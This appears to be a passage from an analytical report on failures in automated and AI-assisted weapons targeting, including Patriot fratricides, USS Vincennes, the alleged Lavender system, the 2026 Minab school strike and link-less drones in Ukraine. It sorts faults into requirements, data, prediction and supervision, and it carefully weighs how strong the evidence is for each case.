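Patriot is an American air-defence system whose batteries each have a radar, a control station and missile launchers. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. A British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait before dawn on 23 March when a missile killed its pilot and navigator. On 2 April, according to The Register (2004), two Patriot missiles brought down the F/A-18 of Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot who was returning to his carrier. Fox News describes another incident in which a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter, and the fighter bombed the radar.

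The battery that hit the Tornado was protecting ground troops from ballistic missiles, but its rules also let it defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, explains that the computer recognised such missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an identification signal. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

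The computer followed its criteria, so this was mainly a failure of validity. The requirement (ψ in the verification notation used earlier) was wrong. The system also relied on the assumption (φ) that friendly aircraft would answer the identification signal, but the Tornado did not.

"Identification friend or foe" (IFF) sends a signal to an aircraft, which replies automatically. Coalition aircraft over Iraq used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and there was also an encrypted form, Mode 4. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working but got no answer, and nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit might not show. Ground crew had checked the Mode 4 equipment before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. Procedures existed for aircraft with failed IFF, but the airmen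 could use them only if they knew about the failure.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The decision was theirs, and they could have prevented the shootdown by waiting. According to the Ministry of Defence, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew's training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on Iraqi weapons or recognising false alarms.

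The crew also lacked information. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they reached their battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a better view of the surrounding air traffic would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft without a working IFF. They had the authority and the means to hold fire, but too little information, time and relevant training to judge well when to do so.

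Less is public about the F/A-18. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, indicates that the system misclassified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that a superior ordered the battery to make its launchers ready, and that the system then fired by itself because it was in automatic mode. If Scharre's account is correct, that crew was on the loop and may not have realised that readying the launchers would start an attack.

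### Missiles, friendly aircraft and corrections

The Defense Science Board reports that in 30 days, Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, with eight successes and one probable success, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the nine missiles and the two aircraft that Patriots shot down were the only targets, 18 per cent of the targets were friendly, although the batteries shot down only about one aircraft per 20,000 sorties. The share is high because real targets were rare, as with the vehicle program's false alarms.

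Even the rate per sortie is very uncertain. With only two shootdowns, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 170,000 sorties to 1 in 5,700. The calculation also treats all sorties alike, though some aircraft never came near a Patriot and others passed several. The board estimated that Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

The board described Patriot's operation as largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. Over Iraq there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft, so the conditions that justified the design did not apply. The board recommended a protocol with more operator oversight and control, and changes to software, displays and training. It also called for better links between air-defence systems, safe corridors for returning aircraft and repairs to Mode 4, the friend-or-foe identification mode, which had performed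 badly in many training exercises before the war.

The British inquiry made 12 recommendations, including more research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail. The head of RAF Strike Command added two practical measures: an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. These measures make φ more likely to hold but do not correct the classification criteria. Those criteria belonged to an American system, so the British could only send their findings to the US investigators and follow up on what they did.

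More operator control is a sensible remedy for the conditions of 2003, but it could be dangerous in a heavy attack, when a crew that checks every track may run out of time. The board expected future conflicts to be harder, with missiles and enemy aircraft arriving together. A better requirement would let commanders choose the degree of automation according to the air traffic and make sure that crews know which mode is active.

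The evidence on the Tornado is strong. British investigators had its data recorder, the wreckage and statements from both countries' personnel, and they praised the US Army's cooperation. They listed eight contributory factors but did not estimate how much each mattered. Caplin (2004), the British defence minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said there was no single cause. The power failure is the most likely explanation for the silent IFF, but it is not proven. The Defense Science Board warned that, across the three incidents, there was often too little data to identify the exact causes.

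### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis combat system had to track aircraft and display their position, height, speed and identification codes, and the captain decided whether to fire.

The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from the ship's recordings that Aegis had correctly shown the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But the crew told the captain that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. One operator had associated a military code with the aircraft, probably because his equipment was still pointed at the airport the airliner had left, which military aircraft also used. Others reported that the aircraft was losing altitude, although the system's data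 showed it climbing.

The crew had correct data and both the authority and the means to hold fire. The whole flight lasted about seven minutes, so they had little time, and they expected an attack. The inquiry concluded that stress and expectation had led them to distort what they saw. This was mainly a failure of supervision, although the design made it more likely. The large displays did not show altitude, so an operator had to compare successive numbers on a smaller screen to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Fogarty recommended looking into showing altitude on the large displays.

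The Patriot crew shot down a Tornado after believing a computer that was wrong, while the Vincennes crew shot down an airliner after failing to take in what a correct computer displayed. Following the computer faithfully would probably have saved the airliner but not the Tornado, so neither trusting the machine nor giving people more control is a safe general rule. Someone has to find out which source of information is more reliable for each decision, and give the crew a display that makes conflicts between the sources obvious.

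The recordings are hard evidence of what Aegis measured, but the explanation of why experienced people misread the data is an inference. The public account was also incomplete. Admiral William Crowe, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the time of the incident, did not publicly acknowledge until 1992 that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters.

### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known allegation about AI targeting relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, and no official inquiry supports it. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* that Israel's army had used a machine-learning system called Lavender to identify suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. The officers said that the system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspects, and that the army treated its output almost as if it were a human decision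 during the first weeks of the war.

The officers said that the army approved this use after staff checked a random sample of several hundred people and found about 90 per cent of the labels correct. An error rate of 10 per cent among 37,000 people would mean that 3,700 were wrongly marked, though the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list. The check measured precision, so it did not show how many fighters the system missed. Its result also depended on what the staff counted as a correct label. One source said that the developers used the term "Hamas operative" loosely, and that their training data included civil defence workers.

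One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. At that pace, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. This check can catch a woman marked by mistake, but it cannot distinguish a male fighter from a male civil defence worker.

Israel's army denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether a person is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently check whether each target meets the legal conditions for attack.

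If the officers were right, the army's use of the system met none of the three requirements, because the label was too broad, a tenth of the results were wrong, and the review was too short to correct them. These remain allegations, but they deserve to be taken seriously because six sources gave detailed and largely consistent accounts, and a denial by the institution they accuse does not refute them. To settle the matter, outsiders would need the system's records and the analysts' written checks, which the army has not released.

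### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian officials cited in The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* said more than 150 people died, including about 120 children. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* notes that there has been no final count. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, an American missile that Iran does not have.

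The school shared a block with buildings of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, which Just Security considers a lawful target. Amnesty International (2026) published annotated satellite pictures from December 2025 that show the school walled off from the military compound, with people in front of the school building.

In Iran, American planners used the Maven Smart System, the descendant of Project Maven. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that the system combined radar signals, satellite and drone pictures and intercepted communications into one view of the battlefield, and suggested how to attack each target. It also used the language model Claude. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Claude's job as scanning and summarising documents. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000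 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times (2026) reported that it does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest.

None of this establishes that AI chose the school, a point also made in The New Indian Express article *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on a Bloomberg investigation. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources, former officers and people familiar with the campaign, blamed the human analysts who had built the target lists over many years. They thought the compound was probably already on such a list and that software comparing old and new pictures might have prevented the strike.

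By September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had identified too much reliance on AI as one of several causes. The accounts are compatible if an old record contained the mistake and people expected the software to catch it. According to Zee News, which also relays Bloomberg's reporting, some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to find outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

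If both descriptions are accurate, users relied on a function that the maker did not accept as its responsibility. Cummings wants engineers to close this kind of gap when they write requirements. Palantir has reportedly since added a function that rechecks the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies, and it has already found some anomalies.

People also had several opportunities to catch the error, according to the reports. An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials bypassed them for "expediency". Bloomberg's sources said that nobody from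 the teams responsible for reducing civilian harm had reviewed the site, and that the Pentagon had cut those teams.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. This pace gives an idea of how many files staff had to check, but not of how much time they had for each one, since they normally review targets in the day or two before a strike.

The reports therefore point mainly to bad data and weak supervision, and possibly to a gap in the requirements. They do not identify a wrong AI prediction. Even an accurate summary of an outdated record would have described the school as a military building.

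### Who has established what about Minab

On 17 September 2026, the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that American forces had carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. According to Gulf News, the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the compound next door. It also found that the United States had not adequately verified the intelligence it relied on, which placed a senior Iranian commander at the site. The mission considered this reckless rather than merely negligent.

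The White House dismissed the report, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. The standard of "reasonable grounds" that the mission used is lower than a criminal court's standard of proof. The mission's account of a commander at the site also differs in emphasis from press reports of an outdated database entry. Both accounts could be true, but only the American targeting file would show how the two pieces of intelligence were connected.

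American investigators have seen far more of the evidence but have not published their conclusions. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a report that the initial inquiry appeared to confirm an American strike, probably caused by an intelligence error on the target list. In mid-October the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing. Other officials said it had been nearly complete for months, and advisers to the defence secretary intended to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House bill would require the Pentagon to send the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but that period would not begin while officials still call the investigation ongoing.

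There is good physical evidence that an American missile hit the school and that pictures taken beforehand showed it was separate from the compound. The account of an outdated record is fairly well supported, since several news organisations heard about it from their own sources. AI's contribution is the least certain. The evidence about it comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may prefer to blame software and others to protect a programme they support, and several later articles repeat the same Bloomberg investigation.

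### Drones without a link in Ukraine

In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer said the Minab school strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Jamming in Ukraine often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, which gives both sides a strong reason to build drones that can finish an attack on their own. In June and July 2026 there were reports of drones in Ukraine attacking without a communications link.

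The absence of a radio link doesn't show how much the drone decided on its own. The pilot may mark a vehicle on the screen, and the drone then follows it for the last few hundred metres after the link fails. Under the American directive, that would count as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. Or the drone may fly to an area and select its own target from the objects its software recognises there. A drone sent to fixed coordinates also needs no link, and one that trails a fibre-optic cable emits no radio signal even though its pilot keeps full control.

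Once a drone loses its link to the operator, nobody can call it back if a bus pulls up beside the target. Whether this is a failure of control depends on the limits people set beforehand. A pilot who marked a tank five seconds before impact decided nearly everything that mattered. A unit that released a drone to search a town for 20 minutes decided much less, so the drone's ability to recognise a military vehicle matters far more.

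These reports come from a war in progress rather than an inquiry. To establish that a drone chose its own target, an investigator would need its software, its mission settings and a record of when the link failed, but the drone usually destroys itself in the attack. Each side also has reasons to exaggerate its own technology or the other's recklessness. The reports are evidence that weapons may now operate beyond their pilots' control, but they do not show how often such weapons hit the wrong target.

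### Where the faults lay

| Case | Requirement | Data | Prediction or classification | Supervision | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and Tornado | Criteria far too broad | No IFF reply; Mode 1 codes missing | Wrong, but followed the criteria | Little time or information; training to trust the system | Official inquiry, published in summary |
| Patriot and F/A-18 | Too much automation for the conditions | Causes not fully public | Aircraft taken for a ballistic missile | Reportedly on the loop, in automatic mode | Short official summary; later accounts |
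| USS Vincennes | Altitude hard to follow on displays | Correct | Computer's tracking correct | Crew misread the data | Official inquiry with recordings |
| Lavender | Allegedly too broad a label | Allegedly mixed fighters with civil defence workers | Allegedly wrong in about 10 per cent of cases | Allegedly about 20 seconds a person | Unnamed officers; army denies it |
| Minab | Reportedly unclear who had to catch old data | Reportedly outdated | No wrong AI prediction established | Reportedly ignored alerts and missed reviews | UN findings; unnamed officials; American report unpublished |
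| Drones in Ukraine | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None possible after the link fails, except limits set beforehand | Reports only |

Supervision was at fault, or allegedly at fault, in every case except Ukraine, where the reports do not establish that anything went wrong. A supervised weapon carries out a wrongful attack only if its supervisors fail to stop it, so almost every investigated case includes such a failure. When an operator recognises a friendly aircraft and holds fire, there is usually no inquiry. These cases therefore do not show that people are the weakest part of these systems.

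Of the faults described in these cases, a wrong prediction by a learned model has the least evidence behind it, appearing only in the disputed account of Lavender. The cases can't establish that such errors are rare, because the two with thorough public inquiries are older than the technology. They do show that accurate predictions would not have been enough. Aegis tracked the airliner correctly, and no published evidence suggests that better image recognition would have corrected the record on Minab unless somebody had asked for a comparison.

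### Why there is no failure rate

To calculate a failure rate, an investigator needs the number of failures and the number of uses. For most weapons both are secret, and even the armed forces may not know the number of failures.

Suppose outsiders know of three wrongful attacks by some system. If there were no others, and the army used the system 10,000 times, the failure rate is 0.03 per cent. If outsiders learned of only one wrongful attack in five, and the army used it 1,000 times, the rate is 1.5 per cent, fifty times higher. The same three case reports are consistent with both rates. The Patriot figures are unusual because the Defense Science Board published the number of sorties, but even they leave a thirtyfold range of possible failure rates.

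Secrecy also limits what outsiders can check about the causes. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and the public version of its findings is only a few pages long. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy who knew exactly which flight profile Patriot treats as a missile could design a weapon to avoid it. There is much less reason to keep secret a finding that staff ignored an alert about old data. Publishing it would help other armed forces avoid the same error and give an enemy little information.

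Independent investigators can often establish the effects of an attack, as Amnesty International did with satellite pictures and video. But they cannot tell from outside what the database contained, what appeared on an operator's screen, or how long anyone looked at it. An armed force could record this information in a protected log and give an independent body access to it, as the NTSB had to the Uber car's data. The draft Senate bill would require some of this record-keeping. The bill's register of failures could eventually help estimate how often a system fails if the Pentagon also counted uneventful uses and checked a random sample of them for errors.
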